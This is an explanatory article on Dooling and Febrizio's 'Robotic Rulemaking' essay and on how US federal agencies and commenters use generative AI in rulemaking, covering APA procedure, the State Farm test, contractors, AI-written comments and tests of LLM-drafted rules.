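# Dooling and Febrizio on "Robotic Rulemaking" and Federal Agencies' Use of AI

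## What is robotic rulemaking, and what does the law require?

Robotic rulemaking is the use of generative AI in making US federal regulations, whether by the officials who write them or by members of the public who comment on them. The phrase comes from *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay that Bridget C. E. Dooling and Mark Febrizio published in April 2023 with Brookings, a research organisation in Washington. Rulemaking is the process by which a federal agency issues a regulation, also called a rule, that has the force of law. Nearly everything in that process is text: the rule, the agency's explanation of it and the public's comments. Dooling and Febrizio asked how the process might change now that anyone could use a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to generate text in response to a prompt.

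Half of the essay is about the public's use of AI. A chatbot could help someone who has never written to an agency turn an opinion into an organised comment, but it could also make it easier to send comments in bulk or under false names. The other half is about work inside agencies, where an LLM might summarise comments, sort them by topic and put an official's outline of a reply into the style of a published rule. Dooling and Febrizio wrote that such uses are in tension with current ideas about who should do the "thinking work" of government. The essay, written when ChatGPT was a few months old, explores possible uses, good and bad, without setting a firm limit on what a machine may draft.

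Dooling is a law professor at Ohio State University. According to her biography there, she spent more than ten years as an attorney, senior policy analyst and deputy chief at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews regulations. Febrizio was a senior policy analyst at the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center when the two discussed the essay on a Lawfare podcast, *Bridget Dooling and Mark Febrizio on Robotic Rulemaking* (2023). Febrizio had also read hundreds of public comments for an earlier study, which informed a first experiment with ChatGPT, *Will ChatGPT Break Notice and Comment for Regulations?* (2023).

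### From idea to court

A car-safety rule that the government repealed in 1981 shows how rulemaking works and how an agency can fail at it. Repealing a rule is also rulemaking, and Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) explains that agencies must generally follow the same procedures to withdraw a rule as to issue one. In 1977 the Department of Transportation had used the rule, Standard 208, to require "passive restraints", devices that protect people in a crash without their having to do anything. Carmakers could choose between airbags and seatbelts that fasten automatically. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the part of the department in charge of the standard, estimated that such devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

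Rulemaking starts with drafting. The idea for a rule may come from a statute, a change of circumstances or someone outside the agency, since any interested person has the right to petition an agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule. In February 1981, for example, Transportation Secretary Andrew Lewis reopened Standard 208 because of the car industry's economic difficulties. Staff must then assemble the evidence and write the legal text and the case for it. Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that sets the steps agencies must follow, covers what an agency must publish and consider when making a rule, but doesn't specify who must write the draft.

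A significant rule next goes to OIRA. This step comes from President Clinton's 1993 executive order, not from the APA, so Standard 208 did not go through it in this form. According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), which does research for Congress, the order requires the agencies it covers to submit significant rules before publication, both as proposals and in final form. If a rule is economically significant, which at that time meant an expected effect on the economy of $100 million or more a year, the agency must also analyse its costs and benefits and ensure that the benefits justify the costs. Presidential directives on rulemaking often leave agencies substantial discretion over whether and how to apply them, according to a longer report from the same service.

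The agency then publishes its proposed rule in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. Section 553 requires this notice to state the time, place and nature of the proceedings, the legal authority for the rule, and either the rule's terms or substance or the subjects and issues involved. NHTSA published its proposal to repeal Standard 208 in April 1981. An agency may skip notice for policy statements, for rules that only interpret existing law, or where it finds good cause and publishes brief reasons. Section 553 applies unless another statute prescribes a different procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*.

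People may then send in "written data, views, or arguments", and the agency decides whether to hear them in person as well; NHTSA did both. The agency must consider the relevant material. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), quoted in a Federal Register notice (2021), the Supreme Court said more specifically that an agency must consider and respond to significant comments. The agency need not count the comments, and Dooling and Febrizio stress that the laws on regulatory decisions generally do not call on agencies to follow public opinion. They add that agencies look for substantive and technical information in comments.

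After that the agency issues the final rule, with what section 553 calls "a concise general statement of their basis and purpose". The preamble comes from this requirement. It is the part of a published rule that explains the agency's reasons and answers comments, separate from the binding text. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure, says in *Drafting Regulatory Preambles* that a preamble covers how the agency determined its legal authority, weighed the record and reached its policy decisions. Most rules cannot take effect until at least 30 days after publication. Anyone with standing may then take the agency to court, as the insurance industry did in the case of Standard 208.

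### The State Farm test

Under the APA a court may set aside a rule that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". Justice White, writing for the Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), gave the phrase its standard meaning. The test is narrow, and judges may not substitute their own judgment for the agency's. But the agency must examine the relevant data and explain its action, including a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". A rule would normally fail if the agency

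- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider,
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem,
- gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it, or
- reached a result so implausible that neither a difference of view nor expertise could account for it.

NHTSA had substantive reasons for the repeal. In 1977 it had assumed that 60% of new cars would have airbags and 40% would have automatic belts. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of cars, and drivers could easily detach most of these belts permanently. The agency concluded that it could no longer predict a significant rise in belt use, and that the cost of roughly $1 billion was therefore unreasonable.

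White reasoned that even if NHTSA was right about detachable belts, that justified no longer accepting those belts, not giving up on airbags, which the agency still regarded as effective. NHTSA had not discussed requiring airbags alone anywhere in its statement. White thought the question of the belts themselves was closer. An agency may repeal a rule because its benefits are uncertain, but it has to explain the uncertainty and not just invoke it. NHTSA had overlooked that an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working by itself, so inertia favours its use. The agency had also not separately analysed belts that do not detach.

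All nine justices agreed about the airbags, but four, in an opinion by Justice Rehnquist, thought the explanation about detachable belts was adequate, though "by no means a model". So judges who accept the same test can disagree about how much explanation satisfies it.

The manufacturers' side also offered the Court other reasons against an airbag requirement, including problems with small cars and public hostility. White refused to consider them because a court can uphold an agency's action only for the reasons the agency itself gave, not for better ones that lawyers supply afterwards. The case went back to the department, and the Secretary later adopted a new version of Standard 208 that phased in passive restraints over four years from September 1986, according to a Justice Department brief.

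Administrative lawyers call this test's requirement "reasoned decision-making." Judges look for it mainly in the agency's written explanation and the record behind it. This matters to Dooling and Febrizio's question because a tool that helps write preambles affects text that may determine whether a court upholds the rule. The case did not require White to consider who may write that text. His opinion requires reasons that the agency gave at the time, and NHTSA lost because it had given none on airbags.

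### Who does the thinking work?

Dooling had already studied a version of this question that didn't involve AI. She and Rachel Augustine Potter, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, investigated the private contractors who help agencies write rules. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Series on Contractors in Rulemaking* is meant to correct the common assumption that contractors aren't allowed to do this work.

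In *How much of rulemaking is done by contractors?*, published by Brookings, Potter first collected federal procurement data for fiscal years 2001 to 2021 under two spending codes, one for regulatory studies and one for cost-benefit studies. Agencies spent an average of $26 million a year on regulatory studies and $13 million on cost-benefit studies. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was by far the largest buyer, at $380.5 million over the whole period. These sums are tiny compared with federal contracting as a whole, but Potter thought they were only a small part of the real total, because agencies can file the same kind of work under general headings or bundle it into larger contracts. The codes can also overstate spending on rulemaking, since some cost-benefit studies have nothing to do with a rule.

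Spending records could not show what the contractors did, so Dooling and Potter surveyed the officials who serve as agencies' contacts on rulemaking, and interviewed 45 agency officials, contractors and experts, for a project that ACUS commissioned. *Rulemaking by Contract* (2022) reports their main finding, that contractors take part in almost every aspect of the process. They do clerical work, such as downloading and organising comments, but they also run surveys, review academic literature, analyse comments and help to draft the replies. Potter told the radio host Tom Temin that some write the first draft of a proposed rule, including the preamble. Practice varies widely, and some agencies never use contractors for rules. In *U.S. federal agency rulemaking support*, the consultancy ICF advertises help with drafting rule text, preambles and responses to comments, and says that this work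 always follows decisions and direction from agency staff.

Federal law bars agencies from contracting out an inherently governmental function, meaning work so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. ACUS explained how this limit applies to rules in *Contractors in Rulemaking* (2022), the recommendation that came out of the study. "Determining" the content of a regulation is inherently governmental. Services that relate to developing a regulation are only "closely associated" with such a function, and agencies may buy them if they supervise the contractor more closely than usual. Government guidance from 2011 allows contractors even to draft regulations. One agency employee told the researchers that a contractor could do everything up to "pushing the big red policymaking button". The distinction between determining a regulation's content and helping to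 develop it is hard to apply, because someone who writes the first draft makes many small choices about content, and a busy official may leave most of them alone.

In *Regulatory Body Shops* (2024), Dooling and Potter distinguished three kinds of contractors: those who do administrative work, those who supply a discrete piece of scientific or technical expertise, and "regulatory body shops", firms whose people work inside an agency for long periods and function like its staff. They saw little danger in the first two but were concerned about the body shops for several reasons.

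One concern about contractors is conflict of interest. With a few exceptions, the ethics laws that bind federal employees do not bind contractors, and an embedded contractor learns a lot about an agency's plans. Potter's spending data include a possible example. Tetra Tech, the largest firm in the data, earned $152 million from this kind of work, nearly all of it from the EPA, while advertising its services to private clients who needed to comply with EPA water rules.

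The quality of reasoning may suffer too. A contractor who wants the contract renewed has a motive to please the agency's leaders, and so may have less reason than a career civil servant to tell them that an argument is weak. Christopher Walker, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, also highlighted what Dooling and Potter call a "doom loop", in which an agency short of staff brings in contractors as a stopgap. Because rules keep coming out, neither the agency's leaders nor Congress notices the shortage, and the agency never rebuilds the skills it lacks.

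These arguments are about incentives more than findings of harm. Potter told Temin that the study had found no contractor breaking ethics rules and no concrete evidence of one skewing a rule, though she added that the researchers had not been asked to look for culprits. Dooling and Potter also acknowledge that some agencies do not have the staff to write their rules without help, which complicates the argument about lost skills.

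Dooling and Potter argued that reliance on body shops could weaken an agency's claim to *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. That argument is out of date because the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* in 2024 (Americans for Prosperity Foundation, 2026). Dooling and Potter's separate warning, that heavy reliance on contractors could cause a rule to violate the APA, does not depend on *Chevron*.

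In response to the study, ACUS recommended that agencies publish policies on contractors, guard against conflicts of interest, and generally disclose a contractor's role in a rule when the work is close to an inherently governmental function. Dooling and Potter went further and suggested that Congress or the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) could classify rule drafting as inherently governmental, as OMB already does for drafting legislation.

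In their 2023 essay, Dooling and Febrizio asked whether a language model might be more or less biased or conflicted than an outside contractor, or whether it would raise different considerations altogether. Because training data shape what a model generates, they thought that drafting with one could reinforce the status quo in some circumstances and help people make new connections in others. The comparison with contractors is imperfect. A model has no contract to renew, although the company that sells it does. The loss of skill carries over more directly, since it can happen whenever agency staff stop doing the work themselves. It is least clear whether the ban on contracting out applies, because an official who drafts a preamble with a chatbot is still formally the federal employee performing the function.

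## What happens when the public uses AI to write comments?

In January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, Febrizio asked it to write a public comment of up to 250 words opposing a Labor Department proposal on when workers count as independent contractors rather than employees. In a commentary for the GW Regulatory Studies Center, Febrizio called the result convincing and compared it to the letters that organised campaigns submit. ChatGPT then wrote a comment supporting the proposal just as easily.

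The objection was fluent, but it wrongly described the proposal as making it easier to classify workers as contractors, when the department was proposing to rescind a 2021 rule that had done so. Febrizio was testing only whether the text resembled a real comment, and real commenters also misread rules.

Febrizio then pasted both comments into GPTZero, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, and it flagged both. As a control, he tried the opening paragraphs of one of his earlier articles, which GPTZero rated as probably human. Three correct answers are very little evidence, because a detector that was right only 70% of the time would get three texts right about one time in three. The test also didn't include AI comments edited to disguise their origin, and a single human text can't show how often the program mistakes human writing for AI writing. Febrizio described the test as quick,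 and he based his conclusion that ChatGPT was unlikely to break public commenting on the website's safeguards.

### Help for people who rarely comment

The Brookings essay Febrizio and Dooling wrote three months later starts with the benefits. Agencies usually accept any text, but the more sophisticated comments follow a professional format and contain technical information. In Nextgov/FCW's *Spamming democracy*, Dooling said that people who write good comments tend to belong to interest groups experienced in the process, while the average person probably doesn't know that rulemaking exists.

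An LLM can put a person's views into the format of a public comment. In the essay's example, someone asks for a comment supporting a Consumer Product Safety Commission rule on fireworks, and adds that fireworks can be traumatic for small children and pets. The chatbot then organises the comment using the reason the person provided. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Role of Technology in Public Participation in the Regulatory Process* (2024), participants at a Washington roundtable suggested that AI could also turn a spoken interview into a written comment, or ask people who state only a preference what knowledge or experience lies behind it.

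In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) tested part of this idea with a survey experiment in which people drafted comments with and without an LLM. The LLM made writing easier for people at every level of education, and the assisted comments received higher quality ratings. But the people who used it did not understand the policy any better, and education remained the strongest predictor of understanding. An agency can therefore infer less than before about a writer's understanding from how well a comment is organised.

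### Mass and malattributed comments

In a mass comment campaign, a group organises its members and supporters to send in identical or nearly identical comments. According to Skerry's *No Comment*, an article for the advocacy group Public Citizen, the organisation's experts usually write a template, which each supporter can revise before sending it under their own name.

Agencies handle these campaigns by using software to group similarly worded comments. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) did the same for *DOCKET*, a dataset of 42.3 million federal comments, using MinHash, which estimates how many short runs of words two documents share. Two copies of a template share nearly all of them. If an LLM rewrites the template for each sender, the argument stays the same but most of the shared runs disappear, so this kind of software may treat the comments as unrelated.

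Dooling and Febrizio expected AI-written variations on the same comment to take up agencies' time. An agency can answer ten thousand versions of one argument with a single response, but staff first have to recognize that the versions make the same argument. Dooling and Febrizio point out that advocates who want to delay a rule might find this extra work useful. AI could also improve mass comments by drawing out supporters' real experiences, which sometimes alert agencies to problems they had not anticipated, though it can just as easily make up such experiences.

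A malattributed comment is one filed under the name of someone who does not exist or did not send it. The law professor Michael Herz coined the term after the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took comments in 2017 on repealing its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. Nextgov/FCW reported that, of the more than 22 million comments the FCC received, New York's attorney general found that over 8.5 million came from a campaign led by broadband companies, many under the names of real people who had not consented. On the other side, a computer science student sent over 7 million comments under names and addresses that software had made up, and neither effort needed an LLM.

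Dooling, Herz, the political scientist Steven Balla and four other scholars studied the problem for ACUS in 2021. They concluded that mass, computer-generated and malattributed comments were not then a crisis for the regulatory state. Malattributed comments were less likely to mislead agencies than one might expect, because agencies don't count comments as votes, so a false name on a short opinion makes little difference. Dooling and Febrizio thought generative AI could change this, because a fabricated comment can now include plausible data and analysis. Regulations.gov, the site most agencies use for comments, warns that knowingly making false statements is a federal offence, but Dooling and Febrizio knew of no one prosecuted for a false comment.

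Dooling and Febrizio suggest the result might be a "pooling equilibrium", a game theory term for a situation in which different kinds of people send the same signals, so whoever receives them treats everyone alike. For example, an insurer that can't distinguish careful drivers from reckless ones charges them all the same premium, and the careful ones overpay. If malicious comments cost almost nothing to produce and look as good as real ones, an agency may assume that any comment could be fake and discount them all. People with real information then lose influence, and the rules get worse.

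Dooling and Febrizio argued that AI-written comments need not lead agencies to discount comments in general, because the APA does not permit an agency to dismiss them all. That argument is weaker when an official quietly gives every comment slightly less weight, since a court may find little evidence of this as long as the preamble answers the main points. A general discount would probably hurt individuals describing their own lives the most, because staff can look up a study that a comment cites but can rarely check whether a firework really frightened a commenter's child.

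### Does it matter who wrote the text?

Better detectors would not solve this problem. The APA requires only that the commenter be a "person", and a person can submit a comment regardless of who or what drafted it. An official who knows that AI wrote a comment still has no direct information about whether its claims are true or whether the sender believes them. Dooling and Febrizio considered whether a warning might prompt staff to read more sceptically, but doubted that this would be reasoned or fair. People who struggle with written English may need the tool most and also be the most likely to trigger the warning.

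Agencies could check commenters' identities, but Dooling told Nextgov/FCW that some people would then not comment. She questioned whether having one's name misused was harmful enough to justify losing their comments.

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), would require agencies to verify, as far as possible, that a human submitted each electronic comment. As introduced, it leaves each agency to set a policy, within OMB guidance, on considering computer-generated comments, which it defines as those whose substance comes primarily from software. It does not ban comments written by AI. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would have to study how common computer-generated comments are. A House committee approved an amended version of the bill by 24 to 19 in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026).

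### Can the website stop a flood?

In 2023, Febrizio was optimistic largely because of the controls built into Regulations.gov. Anyone using the web form must pass a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. Organisations could also send comments in bulk through an application programming interface (API), which lets one computer system pass data to another. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the site, issued API access keys after checking an organisation's details, including its tax number. Key holders had to certify that, to the best of their knowledge, the comments came from real people, and GSA could disable the key of anyone who broke the terms. Each key allowed at most 50 requests a minute and 500 an hour.

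These limits slow a flood of comments but don't stop it. At 500 an hour, 100,000 comments take a little over eight days. A 60-day comment period allows 720,000 through one key, and Febrizio noted that an organisation could have two. The limit also applies to requests, not comments, and GSA publishes instructions for attaching a file of several submissions to a single request. The identity check was probably the stronger protection, since GSA could trace a flood to the holder of the key.

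In August 2025 GSA closed this channel to everyone except federal agencies with approved uses, according to a notice quoted in the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Request Under the Freedom of Information Act* (2025). The center complained that GSA had given no satisfactory explanation, and that the change came while the center's supporters were commenting on a Department of Veterans Affairs proposal about reproductive health services. GSA's documentation still listed the old limits a year later. Frontanes (2026), in *Regulations.gov Guided Copy/Paste Workflow Now Available*, tells users of the campaign software EveryAction that their supporters must now copy a prepared text, follow a link to Regulations.gov and paste it in themselves. The restriction therefore hinders ordinary campaigns as well as automated mass commenting, whether or not those campaigns use AI.

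For most senders, the CAPTCHA is the only remaining barrier. It can limit a program to the speed at which people solve the tests, but people and programs can still work together. Spangher and colleagues, for example, collected data from the site's download page with a scripted browser and had a person solve the CAPTCHAs. Many agencies also accept comments by post or email, which bypass the web form.

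The FCC has its own filing system, so none of these limits would have applied to the net neutrality comments. This is a large exception, because the FCC received 30.6 million of the 42.3 million comments in *DOCKET*. Febrizio had warned that agencies with separate portals might be more vulnerable.

### AI-written comments in real dockets

Comment totals are a poor measure of how much AI people are using. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, Marcum and Paine (2026) found that published comments on Regulations.gov rulemakings rose from about 279,000 a year in 2008–2015 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025. Much of the second period came before ChatGPT, and Marcum and Paine attribute the growth to a few dockets that attract very large, organised responses.

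Until recently, comment totals were also easy to fake. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, explain that anyone attaching a file could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to its count of comments received. In their test, one docket's count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters wrote of 500,000 comments on OMB's 2026 proposal to change the rules for federal grants, but the government had posted only 164,654. GSA removed the question from the form in September 2026.

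There is little direct evidence of AI use. The Technology Policy Institute, in *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, ran 144 comments from two FCC proceedings through another detector, Pangram, which rated 131 as fully human and only two as fully AI-generated. Most came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, so the sample could not show whether AI is being used in mass campaigns. In a filing from the satellite company Embratel, Pangram's AI scores were close to zero for the opening sections, including those on foreign ownership and surety bonds, but above 50% for many of the later, more routine sections. Such a mixed document would be hard to classify under the House bill, which would require an agency to decide whether software "primarily" generated the substance.

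Mass campaigns are harder to assess. Tech Policy Press' *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule* describes an analysis of about 51,000 comments on the OMB grant proposal, which classed about 16% as form letters, from 210 campaigns. The share could be low because most people wrote their own comments, or because some campaigns used AI to vary their letters. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that comments on energy projects and green regulations were often produced by automation and AI, and that some agencies were considering ways to screen them. The excerpt in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) gives no count of these comments.

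Spangher and colleagues studied how closely an LLM's comments resemble the ones people send. For their benchmark, DOCKETBench, they gave models the proposed rules from 558 rulemakings, asked how each rule should change, and compared the answers with the real comments. The benchmark does not detect AI-written comments or estimate how many there are. Without special prompting, only 18–30% of the models' points matched a point from a human commenter, while 65–82% of their framing and style matched. GPT-5-mini opposed the proposal in 5% of its points, compared with 30% for people, and drew on personal experience in less than 1%, compared with about 6% for people.

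The pattern fits the fireworks example, in which the useful part came from the person. Telling GPT-5 to write as a labour union, for example, barely changed the share of its points that matched those in real comments, while giving it facts from other dockets raised that share from 18% to 25%. The results also support Dooling and Febrizio's worry about malicious comments, since a model can produce text that sounds like the public's but lacks the information real commenters would provide. However, a point that no human made may still be a good one, and stronger models than those tested are now available.

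### Guided participation

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, is more hopeful. Caputo argues that rulemaking has become too complex for the public, Congress and the courts to follow. A recent revision of the air-quality standard for fine particles took three years to change a single number, and involved 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble. AI could explain such material in plain terms, identify the assumptions on which the agency's conclusion depends and let people question a long record easily. People could then direct their comments at the assumptions that matter. Caputo envisages AI support for several layers of participation, along with tools that group similar comments and flag near-duplicates written by AI. Caputo thinks current systems could do the basic work but would need testing and monitoring in each field, as well as legal safeguards.

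The proposal depends on people understanding more, the one improvement that Arsenault and Kreps did not find. A tool built to explain a rule might do better than one that helps people write comments about it. Participants in the 2024 roundtable also said that by the time a proposed rule is open for comment, the agency has already invested heavily in it and may not want to change much. Agencies do make some changes, however. Spangher and colleagues matched comments to provisions that agencies later modified. About 11% of those comments had wording that went directly into the final rule, and agencies adopted the substance of another 12% in their own words.

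## What rulemaking work can AI do for agencies?

Agency staff have to read public comments, decide which points matter and answer those in the preamble. In their Brookings essay, Dooling and Febrizio suggested that an LLM could summarise the comments, sort them into categories that staff had set in advance, and cluster similar ones. Set categories work for issues the agency expects, such as cost or legal authority, and clustering can also group comments on an issue nobody expected. Staff would then write a rough outline of the agency's responses, and the model would rewrite it in the style of the *Federal Register*.

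In this workflow, people decide the agency's answer before the model starts writing it. Dooling and Febrizio thought LLMs were most useful when used alongside people who know the subject and can check and add to the output. The model could still influence the answer, because staff who work from its summary may respond only to the points in it.

An agency could also fine-tune an existing model by training it further on texts suited to a particular job. In the essay's example, the EPA's Office of Air and Radiation fine-tunes GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, on its own responses to comments on earlier rules and on material about the Clean Air Act. Dooling and Febrizio argued in a footnote that an agency should make this additional training material public. Readers could then see which past responses the agency had used, but not OpenAI's original training data.

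The same example helps explain their worry that training data could favour the status quo. A model trained on the EPA's old responses would learn the arguments the agency used to defend its old positions. That is useful when the agency wants to be consistent, but less useful when a commenter has new evidence that an old position was wrong.

The essay's account of the technology is out of date. In early 2023, ChatGPT had no internet connection and its training data stopped in 2021, while Bing AI could search the web but still gave false information. Agencies can now give a model the relevant documents in a prompt or let it retrieve them, so fine-tuning is no longer the obvious way to supply past responses. The essay's only comment on regulatory analysis is a brief remark that other tools might help the government catch errors and omissions.

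### Can a model draft a final rule?

In *AI-Generated Regulation*, published by the Washington think tank American Enterprise Institute, Raso (2025) tested AI on a much bigger task than the one Dooling and Febrizio had described. Raso gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a Transportation Department proposal and all the substantive comments on it, and asked it to draft the final rule. The department had already issued its own final rule, so Raso could compare the two.

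The July 2021 proposal required airlines to refund the fee for a checked bag that arrived late. Of about 29 comments, 14 came from airlines, four from consumer groups, two from ticket agents and the rest from individuals and others. Airlines wanted more time before they owed a refund, and consumer groups wanted much shorter deadlines.

Claude's draft followed the format of a final rule but read more like a short summary of one. It dealt with many objections too briefly and left some out. On the deadline, for example, the draft mentioned the "operational challenges" of low-cost and international airlines and gave them 18 hours on domestic flights, without citing evidence that the proposed 12 hours was too short. The department kept 12 hours and explained that airlines could hire couriers on routes with few flights. It rejected the consumer groups' shorter deadlines because an airline that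 already owes a refund has less reason to hurry. A court applying *State Farm* would look for such explanations.

| | Proposed rule | Final rule | Claude, all comments | Claude, four comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund due, domestic flights | After 12 hours | After 12 hours | After 18 hours | After 12 hours |
| Refund due, international flights | After 25 hours | After 15 hours, or 30 if the flight lasts over 12 hours | After 30 hours | After 15 hours |
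| Clock starts | Passenger can leave the plane | Passenger can leave the plane | Passenger reports the bag missing | Passenger can leave the plane |
| Clock can stop at the airport when | Airline notifies passenger that the bag is there | Passenger picks up the bag | Airline notifies passenger that the bag is there | Passenger receives the bag |

Raso was more troubled that Claude's changes to the proposal all favoured the airlines. Raso then repeated the test with only four comments, two from airline associations and two from traveller groups, which together covered most of the issues. The resulting draft was closer to the department's rule. Raso concluded that the number of comments on each side may influence a model too much, even though agencies must consider how persuasive the comments are.

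The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Leaving out 25 comments changes the arguments and details as well as the number of commenters. Raso compared only one draft from each set, and a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The four-comment draft was also stricter than the department on long international flights, requiring refunds after 15 hours instead of 30. A better test would keep the arguments the same, vary how many commenters made each one, and generate many drafts.

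If drafting tools favour the more numerous side, a group could influence a rule by sending more copies of its argument. Agencies themselves don't seem to work that way. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) follows individual obligations in EPA rules from the proposal to the final text. The EPA revised 68.3% of the obligations that at least one commenter supported and 62.3% of those that at least one opposed, a difference that chance could explain.

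Models have advanced greatly since Raso's test, so Claude 3.5's thin answers are poor evidence of how well a current model would draft. The closest newer test is DOCKETBench, although Spangher and colleagues did not ask the models to write a final rule. They measured how often the models agreed with real commenters who addressed the same point. GPT-5 agreed with industry 68% of the time and with labour unions 61%. GPT-5-mini agreed with government commenters 65% of the time and with unions only 48%. Human commenters also tended to disagree with unions, but the models did so more.

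The models also focused less on safety, which was the subject of about three-quarters of the unions' points and 6% of the models'. Spangher and colleagues worry that a tool for summarising comments would have a similar slant, though DOCKETBench doesn't test summaries. They ran GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting, which may have worsened its results.

### Sorting and summarising

The evidence is more encouraging for the narrower jobs in Dooling and Febrizio's workflow. Fan and Yao used an LLM to match comments to the obligations they addressed, then coded 100 cases themselves without seeing its answers. They measured agreement between the LLM and the human coders with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 on whether a comment addressed an obligation and about 0.70 on whether it supported or opposed the obligation. Spangher and colleagues tested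 their matching system on the FCC's net neutrality docket, where the agency had cited individual comments in its responses. The system found 88% of the matches that an earlier researcher had recovered from those citations.

Summaries are harder to assess because even a good one leaves things out. Raso found that Claude 3.5's summaries generally captured the major points, and thought they could save staff a lot of time. But *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) describes an earlier trial, in 2023, in which researchers used LLMs to summarise comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration and found that the models often changed the meaning in subtle but significant ways.

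*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that when AI summarized large sets of opinions, the order of the opinions affected the summary and minority positions got too little coverage. An agency can check for order effects by shuffling the comments and running the model again. Neglect of minority positions is more serious in rulemaking, because a single commenter may be the only one to notice a flaw in the proposal.

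### What agencies already do with comments

Agencies used software to sort comments long before ChatGPT. The regulation scholar Cary Coglianese recalled in GovExec's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* that contractors once photocopied comments, cut them up and sorted the pieces into categories. At least seven federal agencies now report using AI tools to help analyze comments, according to Spangher and colleagues.

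One of them is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*, an entry in the Department of Health and Human Services' inventory of AI uses, the CDC started this work in July 2023 with comments on an amendment to its foreign quarantine rule. Its team first used topic modelling, which finds recurring subjects, and sentiment analysis, which estimates how positive or negative the language is. It then tried generative AI to identify each commenter's stance, which can differ from the tone, since an angry comment may support the rule. The team preferred generative AI to a custom-trained classifier because a classifier trained on one rule's comments may not work on the next rule's.

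The inventory entry listed the tool's stage as "implementation and assessment". By August 2026 the CDC was using it to label commenters as supporting, opposing or neutral, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). HHS's *Use of Natural Language Processing for Topic Modeling* says that staff using the CDC's topic-modelling tool still review all the comments manually. The totals for and against a rule have little legal value, but the labels can help staff find objections that need an answer.

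Bloomberg also reported, citing the Department of Transportation's AI plans, that the department was using agentic AI, which can carry out several steps on its own, to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. The department's *Part I-AI Use Case Strategic Alignment* lists a department-wide comment analyser, but describes only what such a tool could do. *DOT Expands AI Use to Accelerate Modernization and Air Traffic Upgrades* (Bordoloi, 2026) quotes Deputy Secretary Steven Bradbury as saying in July 2026 that the department was using AI to make its rulemaking "faster, more effective". He added that AI could help the department digest tens of thousands of comments, but in the quoted remarks he doesn't name a rule on which it had done so.

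Some other comment tools were only plans when agencies described them. HHS's *Review Regulatory Comments* lists one at the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid as "initiated". Ascher and Lewis write in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that the EPA has announced plans to sort comments with AI under human supervision.

### Plans to draft and repeal rules

In January 2026, ProPublica reported, from department records and interviews with six staff members, that the Transportation Department planned to write regulations with its version of Google Gemini. At a demonstration the month before, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work, according to one of them. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and entered keywords. Gemini produced a document that resembled a notice of proposed rulemaking, but another employee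 recalled that it appeared to lack the binding text of the rule.

In January the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told a meeting that getting a draft from Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. According to meeting notes, he said, "We want good enough." He wanted rules to go from idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days.

The 20 minutes covers producing a text, not gathering the evidence for it. A few keywords contain no data about crashes or costs, so a model given nothing else can only imitate the arguments such notices usually make. NHTSA lost the *State Farm* case because reasons were missing from its rule's preamble, yet one employee remembered the presenter calling most of what goes into preambles "word salad". The department also had fewer people to check drafts, having lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, since President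 Trump returned to office.

There is less evidence that agencies have used AI to draft rules. A staff member briefed on the matter told ProPublica that the department had used AI to draft a still-unpublished Federal Aviation Administration rule. Such accounts are hard to confirm because agencies don't acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings, as Dooling notes in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026).

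The most ambitious plan came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk once led. In July 2025 the *Washington Post* obtained a presentation about DOGE's "AI Deregulation Decision Tool". According to the excerpt in Public Citizen's *WaPo*, DOGE planned to use the tool to analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and expected to find roughly 100,000 of them worth cutting. DOGE aimed to eliminate half of all regulations by January 2026, the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration.

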